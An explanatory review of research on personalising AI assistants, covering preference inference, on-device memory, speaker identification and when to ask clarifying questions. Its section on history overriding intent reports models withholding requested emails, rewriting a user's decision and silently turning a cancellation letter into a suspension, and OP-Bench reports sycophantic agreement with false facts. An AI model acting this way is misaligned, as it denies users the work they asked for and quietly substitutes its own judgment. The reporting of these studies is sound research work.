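Personalising every request is unnecessary, since most are clear. *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search* (2026) trains a system to decide when a query needs rewriting and how to rewrite it. In a live test, users reworded their searches 2.97% less often, and the number of videos they watched for more than ten seconds rose by 1.07%. These figures cover ordinary searches, most of which presumably worked without rewriting, whereas most of the tests on voice requests used only requests that had already failed. This is probably why the gains look small beside the Alexa results.

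For people's names, an assistant may not need data from other users. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) gives a formula for choosing among people with the same name in a user's stored facts. A person gets one point for being in the current conversation, up to one point for their connection to each person in it, and up to 0.25 points for how recently the assistant stored a fact about them.

Suppose a user is talking to Priya and mentions Sam. A colleague called Sam accounts for 60% of Priya's recorded connections, which adds 0.6 points to the 0.125 he gets for a fairly old fact, for a total of 0.725. A cousin called Sam accounts for 10% and gets the full 0.25 points for a new fact, for a total of 0.35. The formula converts these scores into probabilities of 68% and 32%, so the assistant assumes the user means the colleague. The fame of any Sam outside the user's records has no effect.

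### Keeping the history on the device

The more an assistant relies on a user's history, the more personal data it needs. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data that the company had kept out of reach for years. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) lists messages and emails among the information Siri can use. The new Siri runs on a version of Google's Gemini model. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has a three-tier privacy architecture and that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says data is never stored.

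Keeping the history on the user's phone and making the final choice there limits what a company sees. *PriCoRec* (2026) does this for advertisements. A server sends the phone a shortlist with a relevance score for each item, and a small model on the phone reorders the list using private information that the server never receives. For "play Hello", a server could send several songs with that title, and the phone could pick one based on what its owner has played.

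But the phone can choose only from the shortlist. If the server selects the five most popular songs called "Hello", a user who wants the sixth will not get it, no matter how often they have played it. The music service will also still know which song it sends, so the arrangement hides more from the assistant's maker than from the service.

Phones also have limited memory. *From Volume to Value* (2026) argues that storing all of a user's data on the device is infeasible and proposes keeping only the parts that reveal preferences. For an ambiguous phrase, the assistant could store "by 'one', this user means any song" and delete the recordings of the individual requests.

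A device can also learn from its user's corrections itself. *YazSes* (2026), a dictation program that transmits nothing, keeps an encrypted record of these corrections if the user agrees, and uses it to propose changes to its own settings. Before recommending a change, it checks whether the change would also have helped with later dictation that it had set aside. The developers have not yet measured how much this improves accuracy, because that would require long-term records from individual users.

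Keeping histories private would also make it harder for a company to find out how often its assistant overrides what people meant, or to choose a good weight for the majority's preference, because for both it needs to see several choices by the same person. A phone could calculate how often its owner repeats a choice and send only that figure. The company would then learn how consistent its users are without learning what they listen to.

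## Inferring preferences the user never stated

Suppose someone who has always booked cheap restaurants and compact rental cars asks an assistant to book a flight. The booking tool needs a class of travel, which the user hasn't mentioned. A personal index can't supply it, because the user's history contains no flights. The assistant could choose the class that most travellers book. Or it could infer from the restaurants and cars that this user likes to save money, and choose economy.

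Both methods would probably pick economy for this user. They differ for someone who stays in five-star hotels and rents full-size cars, for whom the majority's choice of economy may be wrong. User embeddings helped Amazon's shopping system make a similar inference, from organic coffee to organic tomatoes. Newer systems instead have a language model describe the preference in words, then use that description to fill in a tool call.

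### Recall, induction and transfer

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a test of this ability with 4,695 cases and 459 user histories. A history averages about 15 conversations and includes the assistant's tool calls, such as a restaurant search with the price range set to "cheap". A new request then leaves out at least one argument, and the model has to complete the call.

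The researchers separate arguments that specify what the user wants from those that specify how they want it. A destination or date changes with every request, so past behaviour is little help in predicting it. A class of travel, a price range or a heater's energy-saving mode is more likely to reflect a lasting preference. The test covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, saving energy, and doing things alone.

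The difficulty of a case depends on how often the history contains the missing choice.

| Type of case | What the history might contain | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| recall | several economy bookings | 1,375 |
| induction | one economy booking, plus cheap restaurants and compact cars | 1,944 |
| transfer | cheap restaurants and compact cars, but no class of travel | 1,376 |

In a recall case, the model can copy what the user did before. In an induction case, the single booking could be an accident, so the model needs to check it against the user's other choices. In a transfer case, the model has nothing to copy.

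Sometimes an assistant should leave an argument empty because the user's history doesn't establish a preference that would fill it. Similarly, if a listener says "Play one by Metallica" and wants any song, the assistant should leave the song title empty rather than fill in "One".

### How PREFINE forms a preference

Yoon and colleagues also developed PREFINE, a method that keeps a short written description of the user's preferences. It updates the description after every conversation by giving a language model three roles.

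1. A generator reads the current description, the latest conversation and its tool calls, and proposes a new description.
2. A verifier compares the proposal with the whole history. It checks whether the evidence supports the proposal, whether the wording is general enough to apply elsewhere, whether it could guide a decision, and whether it fits the user's behaviour over time.
3. If the verifier rejects the proposal, a refiner rewrites it using the verifier's objections. This can happen up to five times.

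In one example, a user rents a compact car in the seventh conversation and the generator proposes "prefers compact cars". The verifier rejects this because it relies on one conversation and only restates the choice. The refiner changes it to "prefers budget-friendly options", which fits the earlier conversations too, and the verifier accepts it. When the user later asks for a flight, the model uses this description to fill in economy class.

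The verifier can be too lenient, though. In another example, a user had made only one request, for films with an average rating of 6. The verifier rejected "prefers moderately rated movies" as too specific, but eventually approved "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones", even though one film search is weak evidence of a person's taste in hotels. The guess did match the user's later bookings of a compact car, a cheap restaurant and a one-star hotel.

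### How well it worked

The researchers scored the completed calls with Overall-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. A model scores higher for filling in the right arguments and lower for wrong or missing ones. The table gives GPT-5's scores for requests with no other context, such as "Book a flight for my trip".

| What GPT-5 received | Recall | Induction | Transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the full history | 52.73 | 48.14 | 21.17 | 40.68 |
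| five retrieved utterances | 32.18 | 39.25 | 17.49 | 29.64 |
| five notes from A-MEM, another memory system | 61.42 | 58.45 | 19.58 | 46.48 |
| PREFINE's description | 82.33 | 76.19 | 39.92 | 66.15 |

Ordinary retrieval did worse than giving GPT-5 the user's whole history. It selects the utterances most similar to the new request. For a flight, these are likely to be about travel, but the evidence that the user is thrifty may be in a restaurant booking that shares few words with the request. A-MEM, which turns each exchange into a note and links related notes, helped when the user had made the same choice before, but not in transfer cases.

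PREFINE nearly doubled GPT-5's transfer score, but the new score was still less than half the model's recall score. Across all five models, the average transfer score rose from 17.51 to 32.31. Transfer was even harder when the history included choices that went against the user's usual pattern, such as an expensive hotel among cheap ones. In those cases, PREFINE scored 17.38 on the omitted arguments, compared with 12.29 for the full history.

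In tests with three smaller models, again on requests without context, most of the improvement came from checking the description against the history.

| Method | Average Overall-F1 |
|---|---|
| full history | 29.66 |
| description without any check | 21.51 |
| description rewritten up to five times without a check | 13.43 |
| description checked and rewritten up to five times | 57.94 |

Rewriting without a check made the description worse, perhaps because each version moved further from what the user had done. Allowing ten rewrites with a check gave no further improvement.

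The descriptions also worked with tools added after PREFINE wrote them. When the researchers added seven new functions and left the descriptions unchanged, the score of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the smaller models, on requests without context rose from 41.72 with the full history to 66.67 with PREFINE. This helps an assistant that keeps gaining features, since it doesn't have to relearn its users' preferences each time.

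However, Yoon and colleagues assembled many of the histories artificially. The conversations about restaurants, cars and flights came from a collection that doesn't record who took part. The researchers grouped conversations that expressed the same preference and treated each group as one user. They then mixed in unrelated and conflicting conversations, and made sure the choices supporting the intended preference outnumbered those against it.

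The test is therefore based on the assumption that someone who rents compact cars also wants to fly economy, but no traveller confirmed this. The researchers asked 19 people whether choices such as a compact car or free entry indicate a preference for low cost, and the answers matched the researchers' labels 89.7% of the time. That supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the same person tends to make all of these choices. For example, a traveller might eat cheaply to afford a better seat.

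The test also poorly measures how well a model recognises unusual users. Among the transfer cases about cost, the correct answer was the low-cost option in 590 and the high-cost option in 44. A system that always assumed people wanted to save money would choose correctly between the two in 93% of these cases.

### Hidden profiles and real phone records

An assistant can fail because it doesn't know a preference or because it doesn't apply one it knows. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity*, tested only whether models apply preferences, by giving them written descriptions of what each user liked. A language model graded the results from 0 to 5, and the best average for personalisation was 3.78, even when the researchers had already selected the tools for the task. A model may therefore know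 a preference and still not use it well.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *UserToolBench* to test whether models can infer a user's preferences from past interactions. They wrote profiles of ten users, based on records of real interactions with identifying details removed. A simulated user made requests that fitted the profile, and a language model with access to the profile produced the correct tool calls, which people then checked. The models being tested were given only the earlier interactions, the new request and the available tools, not the profile. For example, a user might ask for a hotel near an airport without giving a budget, and the model would have to infer the budget from past behaviour.

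The best of nine models, GLM-5, produced exactly the right sequence of calls 49.36% of the time. Under a more relaxed score, other sequences that completed the task also counted.

| Model | Exact match | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.36% | 69.73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.49% | 72.55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.98% | 67.71% |

Yin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to choices that are plausible in general but wrong for the particular user. But the exact score also measures other skills, so it can't be read as the rate at which models understand people's preferences. Depending on the model, 82% to 97% of failed attempts contained a mistake in the order of the calls or in how one call depended on another, and 41% to 54% violated one of the user's constraints. A single attempt could contain both kinds of mistake.

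In about a third of the tasks, the request lacked important information, and the model had to decide whether it could recover the missing detail from the history or needed to ask. GPT-5.4 did best on these tasks, at 42.22%. Qwen 3.6 Plus got only 19.52% of them right, compared with 58.02% of the tasks that needed a single tool.

Longer histories didn't consistently help either. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% in the first third of the interactions to 31% in the last third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 30% to 45%. A longer history contains more evidence of the user's preferences, but also more irrelevant detail.

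*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two months of records from 91 Android users to test agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Annotators identified 775 tasks in which the user's earlier records revealed a preference. They then chose a vaguer wording of each request that left out the preference, for example by not naming the app the user normally shops in. The correct actions were the ones the user had actually taken.

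The main score penalizes early mistakes more heavily, because opening the wrong app can make every later step fail. GPT-5.1 scored 52.3 with complete instructions but 22.9 with vague ones. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, fell from 52.9 to 26.6. The researchers then gave Qwen3-VL different kinds of information about the user.

| Information added to the vague request | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 26.6 |
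| recent records | 33.2 |
| profile written by a language model | 35.2 |
| similar records | 35.4 |
| groups of similar tasks (HIM-Agent) | 42.3 |

HIM-Agent, the researchers' own method, recovered about 60% of what the model had lost. It groups past tasks by comparing both the wording of the instructions and the actions that followed, then shows the model a typical example from the relevant group. When it compared only the wording, the score was 37.3. People's actions after a request therefore helped show what they meant, as with Apple's listening data.

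PersonalAlign also asks agents to suggest routine tasks before the user makes any request. In 100 situations where the user needed no help, GPT-5.1 still made a suggestion 62% of the time when it had only recent records, and 49% of the time with HIM-Agent.

The vague instructions in PersonalAlign mostly test recall, because annotators included a preference only if the user's records repeatedly supported it. Yoon and colleagues test the harder task of inference, but with invented users. Neither study shows how often a real person's choice of restaurant predicts which class they want to fly.

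### What other people's choices can reveal

To infer that a user who chooses compact cars would prefer economy flights, an assistant needs evidence that the two preferences go together. If the user has never booked a flight, that evidence can come from other users' data. Pooled data is therefore useful for more than finding the most common choice.

Suppose there are two kinds of traveller, and pooled data reveals the following pattern. (The figures are invented.)

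| | Thrifty travellers | Comfort-seeking travellers |
|---|---|---|
| share of all users | 60% | 40% |
| choose a cheap restaurant | 80% | 30% |
| rent a compact car | 70% | 20% |
| fly economy | 95% | 30% |

Overall, 69% of people fly economy, so an assistant that follows the majority books economy for everyone. Now take a user who has chosen one cheap restaurant and one compact car. If these choices are independent within each group, the odds that the user is thrifty are

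$$\frac{60}{40} \times \frac{80}{30} \times \frac{70}{20} = 14$$

This is a probability of about 93%, which raises the chance that the user wants economy from 69% to 91%. For someone who chose an expensive restaurant and a larger car, the odds are

$$\frac{60}{40} \times \frac{20}{70} \times \frac{30}{80} \approx 0.16$$

This user has about a 14% chance of being thrifty and a 39% chance of wanting economy. Based on data from all users, the assistant's best guess is now that this user wants a higher class, although most people fly economy and this user has never booked a flight.

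Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to how chatbots answer questions in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Their system, CAPE, uses complete sets of preferences to learn which ones tend to occur together. It then asks a new user up to five questions and infers the rest of their preferences. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE treats a preference for formal definitions as more likely and asks about that next.

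The researchers measured how well the resulting answers suited simulated users, on a scale where 0 is an answer written without any information about preferences and 100 is one written with all of them. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four subjects. Assuming that everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5 without asking any questions. When the researchers removed what CAPE had learned about which preferences go together, its scores stayed close to that score however many questions it asked. Users' replies helped mainly because CAPE could infer preferences it hadn't asked about.

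### A thousand simulated people

Collecting such data from real users raises privacy concerns, so some researchers have tried to simulate it. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, studied assistants that offer help without being asked. They had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 invented people, each with a profile based on US census statistics and a week's schedule of activities. At various points an assistant offered help, and the simulated person reacted and explained why. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

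The researchers sorted the preferences into five kinds: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much the assistant may do on its own, how it should communicate, and how it should adapt to the situation. They then trained a model small enough for a phone to identify which kinds mattered at a given moment and respond accordingly.

In simulated tests, the original model was right about whether to interrupt in 14.0% of cases. Training it only to imitate good responses raised this to 39.3%, and also training it to recognise the five kinds of preference raised it to 81.7%. Data from 100 simulated people worked much better than data from 10, but data from 1,000 brought no further improvement, possibly because the additional people were too similar to the others.

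The simulated population showed which preferences vary between users, but not what a given user prefers. A study with 34 real participants found the same pattern: they all explained their choices in terms of timing, control and style, but wanted different things on each. For example, two people may both care about control, but one wants the assistant to ask before acting and the other wants it to act without asking.

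Participants preferred the personalised response to an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons. The assistant had tailored these responses to simulated people rather than to the participants, so the result can't show that it learned what each participant wanted.

A further stage does learn from the individual user. When a user rejects a suggestion and describes what they wanted instead, the system compares the model's internal activity for the suggestion with its activity for the description. It stores the average difference for each kind of preference and adds it to the model's activity when writing later responses. The adjustment grows stronger if the user repeats a complaint and fades if they don't. In simulated situations that weren't in the model's training data, the adjusted model's timing was ten percentage points better than the shared model's, but the difference was not statistically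 significant.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used seven datasets of real people's decisions to test what a language model has already learned about people's choices. For a traveller, they asked the model to estimate how much the person would pay to save an hour. They turned such estimates into a starting prediction, then updated it each time the person made a choice.

Before a person had made any choices, a system that started with a language model's knowledge predicted their decisions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one with no initial information. Measured by the probabilities assigned to people's choices, that knowledge was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the data. On most of the datasets, the model did almost as well without any information about the individual. It mainly supplied information about what people in general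 want from a train or a car.

Language models were also much too confident in these estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the models for a plausible range for each estimate, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold. An assistant that relied on the original ranges would barely change its guess when the user made a different choice. Giving the majority's preference too much weight would have the same effect. The researchers therefore used a wider range of their own.

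### Preferences that users can check

Commercial assistants are gaining access to the kind of information these methods need. Apple released the new Siri in beta in September 2026. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness, and App Actions* (2026) lists its features as personal context, awareness of what is on the screen, and the ability to act in apps. Ahmed suggests that Siri's access to messages and emails may be less invasive than it sounds. But access to an email about a hotel booking doesn't mean Siri infers anything about the owner's taste in flights.

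Amazon's published examples for Alexa+, such as remembering a user's favourite football team, are simpler than the inferences in these studies. Users supply this information themselves, so they can easily tell when it is wrong. If an assistant instead infers from a few restaurant bookings that a user is thrifty, the user may notice that it keeps finding cheap hotels but never learn why.

Whether users can correct an inferred preference depends partly on how the system stores it. A user embedding or an adjustment to a model's internal activity is a set of numbers that users can't interpret. PREFINE's description is ordinary text, and Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users read and correct it. They also warn that a company could use inferred preferences to steer people's choices instead of completing their requests. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems tell users when a response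 relies on an inferred preference and let them change it. A traveller who sees "prefers budget-friendly options" could add "except on overnight flights", an exception the system could not have inferred from restaurant bookings.

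## When history misleads and when to ask

An assistant can describe a user's preferences correctly and still misread a request. Suppose PREFINE has recorded that a traveller prefers budget-friendly options, and the traveller asks for a hotel for a wedding anniversary. The cheapest room would match years of past bookings, but it probably isn't what the traveller wants this time. Applying a user's history to a request it doesn't fit is over-personalisation. This resembles an override, except that the assistant follows the user's own past instead of the majority.

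### Memories that get in the way

Chatbots with long-term memory often over-personalise, as Hu, Long and colleagues found in *OP-Bench* (2026). They used 20 people's long-running conversations to write 1,700 test cases for three faults.

| Fault | What the chatbot does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| irrelevance | brings the user's history into an answer that doesn't need it | 418 |
| repetition | gives nearly the same answer to different questions | 882 |
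| sycophancy | agrees with the user even about false facts or events that never happened | 400 |

In one test case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. A chatbot loses marks if its answer refers to the user's interest in cooking.

The researchers tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval of past messages, and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

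This comparison is a little unfair to memory, because a chatbot with no information about the user's cooking can't mention it. The cases closest to an ambiguous request are 100 questions that touch on the user's interests but aren't about the user. With MemU, GPT-4o-mini's score on these fell from 99.6 to 37.4. A Metallica fan's request poses a similar problem, since the fan's history is clearly on topic but may not show what they mean by "one".

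Hu and colleagues trace over-personalisation to two causes. The memory systems retrieved stored facts even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention per word as the question. Some fixes improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20%, but reduced performance on a test of recalling useful facts by up to 8.5%. Gentler fixes preserved recall but improved the score by at most 6.7%. The models tested are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

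### When the user changes direction

History can even override a clear instruction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models each spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conversation, such as an email offering Alex the job back when the executive had defended the removal throughout.

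The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of its 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same instructions without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the history changed their behavior. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly apologies or softer wording.

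Some of this resistance is defensible, because the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good human adviser might also have asked for one. Changing the decision inside the message is harder to defend. In another test, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 contained an email that announced something else, such as a pause before going public.

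Yang then tested whether people notice such a change. In an experiment with 360 participants and a scripted assistant, everyone chose to withdraw from an imaginary investment and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter suspending the investment and did not point out the difference. Forty-five of the 60 sent it. On a seven-point scale, this group rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 for people whose assistant did what they asked.

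Some of the 45 senders may have been happy with the change, since 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring one. The clearest failures are the other 11 senders, who sent the suspension letter but still said they wanted to cancel. Like the listeners who let "One" play, they accepted something close to what they had asked for.

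These instructions were clear, so there was no reason to use history to change them. When a request is ambiguous, it is appropriate to use history to choose among the meanings the words allow. Amazon's music search roughly followed this limit by weighting the words four times as heavily as the listening history, so that naming M.I.A. could outweigh a taste for disco.

### Facts that are out of date or about someone else

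A history can also mislead because it is wrong. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* gives the example of a daily meeting with a colleague called Alex that has moved from 9:30 to 10:45. An assistant helping to write a message about the meeting may retrieve the old time, or the time of a meeting with a different Alex.

The researchers tested this with 1,200 unfinished messages and an artificial store of facts. When the store kept every fact, 70.3% of the prompts it prepared for the language model contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one. When it filed each new value in the same slot as the old one and retrieved only the latest, none did. The test changed 80% of the facts at least once, probably far more than change in most people's lives. But the errors reached users' text, at least with small models. One model repeated an outdated value in 45 of 240 completions, and another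 did so in 67.

The difficult part is filing each update correctly. If the assistant misses an update, it keeps using the old value, and if it files one in the wrong slot, it can erase a fact that was still correct. Four language models recognised over 98% of the updates, compared with 81% for a set of fixed rules. But the models sometimes put a fact in the wrong slot, so only 56% to 64% of the prompts they produced contained the current value and no wrong one, compared with 78% for the rules. On 32 questions from a public collection of conversations, where the system had no fixed list of slots, the best method linked the old and new values only about 6% of the time.

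In the artificial test, 12.1% of prompts contained facts about the wrong person. The formula that chooses among people by their connections, as with the two Sams, reduced this to 3.2%, but it can't help if the store treats two people called John as one person.

Preferences also change. Suppose a listener has clearly chosen "any Metallica song" 30 times and then starts to mean "One". If the assistant counts all choices equally and gives the 80/20 split a weight of 4, the listener has to choose "One" 28 times before the assistant changes its guess. If each new choice instead reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, two choices are enough. A new any-song listener would still need only three choices to move the assistant away from the majority reading. However, a couple of unusual requests can also change the guess.

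### One speaker, several listeners

People in a household may share one account on a kitchen speaker. Suppose a parent says "Play one by Metallica" 30 times and always wants any song, while a teenager says it ten times and always wants "One". Three-quarters of the account's 40 requests are for any song, so the assistant learns that reading for both people. This is pooled training on a small scale, with the majority taken from the household instead of all users. Most people who say these words mean "One", as the teenager does, so an assistant with no history would have served the teenager better.

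*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which tests memory in conversations among several people, lists a similar error, in which a system overwrites one member's exception with the group's rule. Such confusion can have more serious consequences than playing the wrong song. *AFA* (2026) describes a grandmother who asks about her medication and gets an answer shaped by her grandson's questions about games. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found reports of assistants attaching one person's history to another in homes, care settings and shared cars.

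The obvious remedy is to recognise who is speaking and keep a separate history for each person. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, adapted Alexa's voice comparison to the members of each household. This reduced the equal error rate by 45% to 71% in simulated households of two to seven people with similar voices, and by 49.2% on Amazon's own data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

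Voices change over time, however. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people's first recordings with later ones, using a threshold that accepted the wrong person about 2% of the time. The system failed to recognise the right person in 29.8% of recordings made within a day and 55.6% of those made about a year later. The recordings deliberately varied in background noise and the speaker's condition, which made the task harder. A stronger voice model did much better, but its failure rate still rose from 5.2% to 13.0% over time.

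If the assistant doesn't recognise a speaker, it can fall back on the majority reading. A listener who wants any Metallica song would then hear "One" again, however often they had corrected it. The assistant may instead create a new profile for the voice, which splits one person's history. If the listener's requests end up in three profiles, and each needs three clear choices, the listener has to correct the assistant nine times.

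A looser threshold makes the system less likely to split one person across several profiles, but it mixes more people together. Zhang and colleagues had some success updating a stored voice only after an especially confident match. In tests with artificial voices, this improved answers to personal questions by 3.9 percentage points over keeping the first recording, and by 11.6 points when recording conditions varied. The system still created almost two profiles per speaker, and nearly four when conditions varied.

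Guests need different treatment from household members. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) argues that a household system has to expect speakers whose voices match no member. For a guest, the assistant can reasonably choose the meaning that most users intend, provided it doesn't add the guest's requests to anyone's history.

### When a question is worth its cost

When neither the majority nor the user's history settles what a request means, the assistant can ask. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule from decision theory. The assistant estimates the value of its best action after each possible answer, averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of acting now. It should ask only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking.

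The rule becomes simple if the answer settles the matter and every wrong action costs the same. Let *p* be the probability of the best reading, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of a question. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, while asking costs *c* and leads to the right action. The assistant should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > c$$

Suppose the assistant is 80% confident and a question costs 0.3.

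| Mistake | Cost of the mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong song | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | play the song | 70% |
| wrong purchase | 10 | 2.0 | 0.3 | ask | 97% |

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to measure the loss a person risks by acting without full information. It predicts that people's decision to ask depends on their uncertainty mostly when a mistake would be serious. This matches the table, where the same doubt justifies a question about a purchase but not about a song.

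The assistant's probability estimate has to be right for the user who is speaking, not for users in general. If the assistant was trained on labels that recorded everyone who tolerated "One" as wanting it, it may be 99% confident without good reason and never ask what the user meant.

The assistant should also compare asking with its safest action, which may not follow the most likely reading. In the earlier example of "get rid of these files", deleting had an expected loss of 20 and archiving only 0.8. If asking has a loss of 0.3, it is still worthwhile, but its benefit is the 0.5 difference from archiving, not the 19.7 difference from deleting. If asking has a loss of 1, the assistant should archive the files without asking.

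A question can help with later requests if the assistant remembers the answer. Suppose a listener who wants any song never complains about "One", and each unwanted play counts as a loss of 0.1. If there is a 20% chance that the user is such a listener, playing "One" has an expected loss of 0.02 per request, so asking a question, which counts as a loss of 0.3, isn't worthwhile for one request. But this listener's behaviour would never reveal the mistake, and after 16 requests the expected loss reaches 0.32. A single question could therefore be worth asking someone who uses the phrase every week.

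How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for the same person, where a question about one task takes attention from the others. An agent can sometimes search for the missing information itself, or continue with other work while it waits. These options suit an agent planning a trip better than a smart speaker that someone has just asked to play music.

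### Models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

A model may recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer without asking what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One of the ambiguous questions was who played Annie, a role that different actresses played in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to respond, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

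The first figure may overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the real cases. But the gap between how often the models judged questions ambiguous and how often they asked for clarification is too large for this to explain fully. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, apparently because the passages made the questions look answerable. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also usually answered without asking in the test with several valid readings per question.

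Research agents have more reason to ask, since a misunderstanding can waste a long search. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed details from research questions and scored the new answers against what the original questions required. Removing all the important details lowered the scores by 26% to 65%. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of these cases, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer.

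One original question was about the inhaled drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the operation from the question, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. This was a reasonable answer to the shorter question. More generally, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could check every source and still not notice the misunderstanding.

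### Choosing the few questions that matter

An assistant that does ask needs to choose its questions well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is more useful than asking about the food.

To teach a small language model to make such choices, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 details from each. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered, so it learned to prefer questions that revealed them.

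With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share of these details that the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. With no questions allowed, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details.

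The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with both versions, answering as many questions as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures' match to the photographs also improved about twice as much, although the improvement was small with both versions. Each question was about 21 words longer, which is easy to manage on a screen but tiring to hear from a speaker.

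These participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer. But someone who asks for "one by Metallica" may not have decided between the song and the band. Asking them "Do you mean the song called 'One'?" might create a preference instead of revealing one.

### If questions annoy people

Amazon's objection to confirming Alexa's rewrites, that questions add friction, is strong for music but weaker for decisions people care about.

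In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a car. The half who first answered two questions about their preferences were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. But they also spent less time checking its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with deliberate mistakes.

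People were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install a smart lock themselves or hire someone, then follow the answer but recommend an installation that misses the user's deadline. An assistant that asks a question before a purchase should therefore still show the user the important details before it pays.

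Stating the assumption is often a good alternative to asking. Before the music starts, the assistant can say "Playing the song called 'One'", which takes a second and shows how it interpreted the request. "Playing Metallica" would not show which interpretation it chose.

Suppose stating the assumption carries a loss of 0.05. If the assumption is wrong, the user notices in time in 80% of cases and corrects it, for a loss of 0.3. In the other 20%, the mistake causes its full loss. If the assistant is 80% confident in its assumption, the expected losses are as follows.

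| What the assistant does | Song | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| acts silently | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| states its assumption, then acts | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| asks first | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With these invented figures, stating the assumption is best for the song and asking is best for the purchase. Stating the assumption has this advantage only if the user has time to react. The research agents that stated their assumptions went on to write a full report, and in three of four comparisons their scores fell further than those of agents that hadn't recognised the gap. The agents that stated assumptions may have faced harder cases, but nobody could correct them before they finished.

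A listener should be able to correct the assistant just as quickly, by saying "No, any song" to change the music without repeating the whole request. The assistant should then remember the correction for that listener only. Alexa's shared rewrites spread corrections to everyone who used the same words, so Taylor Swift fans could change what Pink Floyd fans heard.

*Trail* (2026), a study of smart-home control, includes a test of this kind of memory. A user corrects the assistant with "No, I meant the store room light" and later repeats the original phrase, expecting the assistant to choose the store room. But each simulated home has only one user, so the test can't show whether the assistant would apply the correction to the rest of the family.

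A correction may also be temporary. Someone who says "No, any song" may be tired of "One" tonight and want it again next week. The assistant can therefore record the correction as one clear choice of the any-song reading, which loses weight as the listener makes new choices, instead of as a permanent rule about what "one" means.
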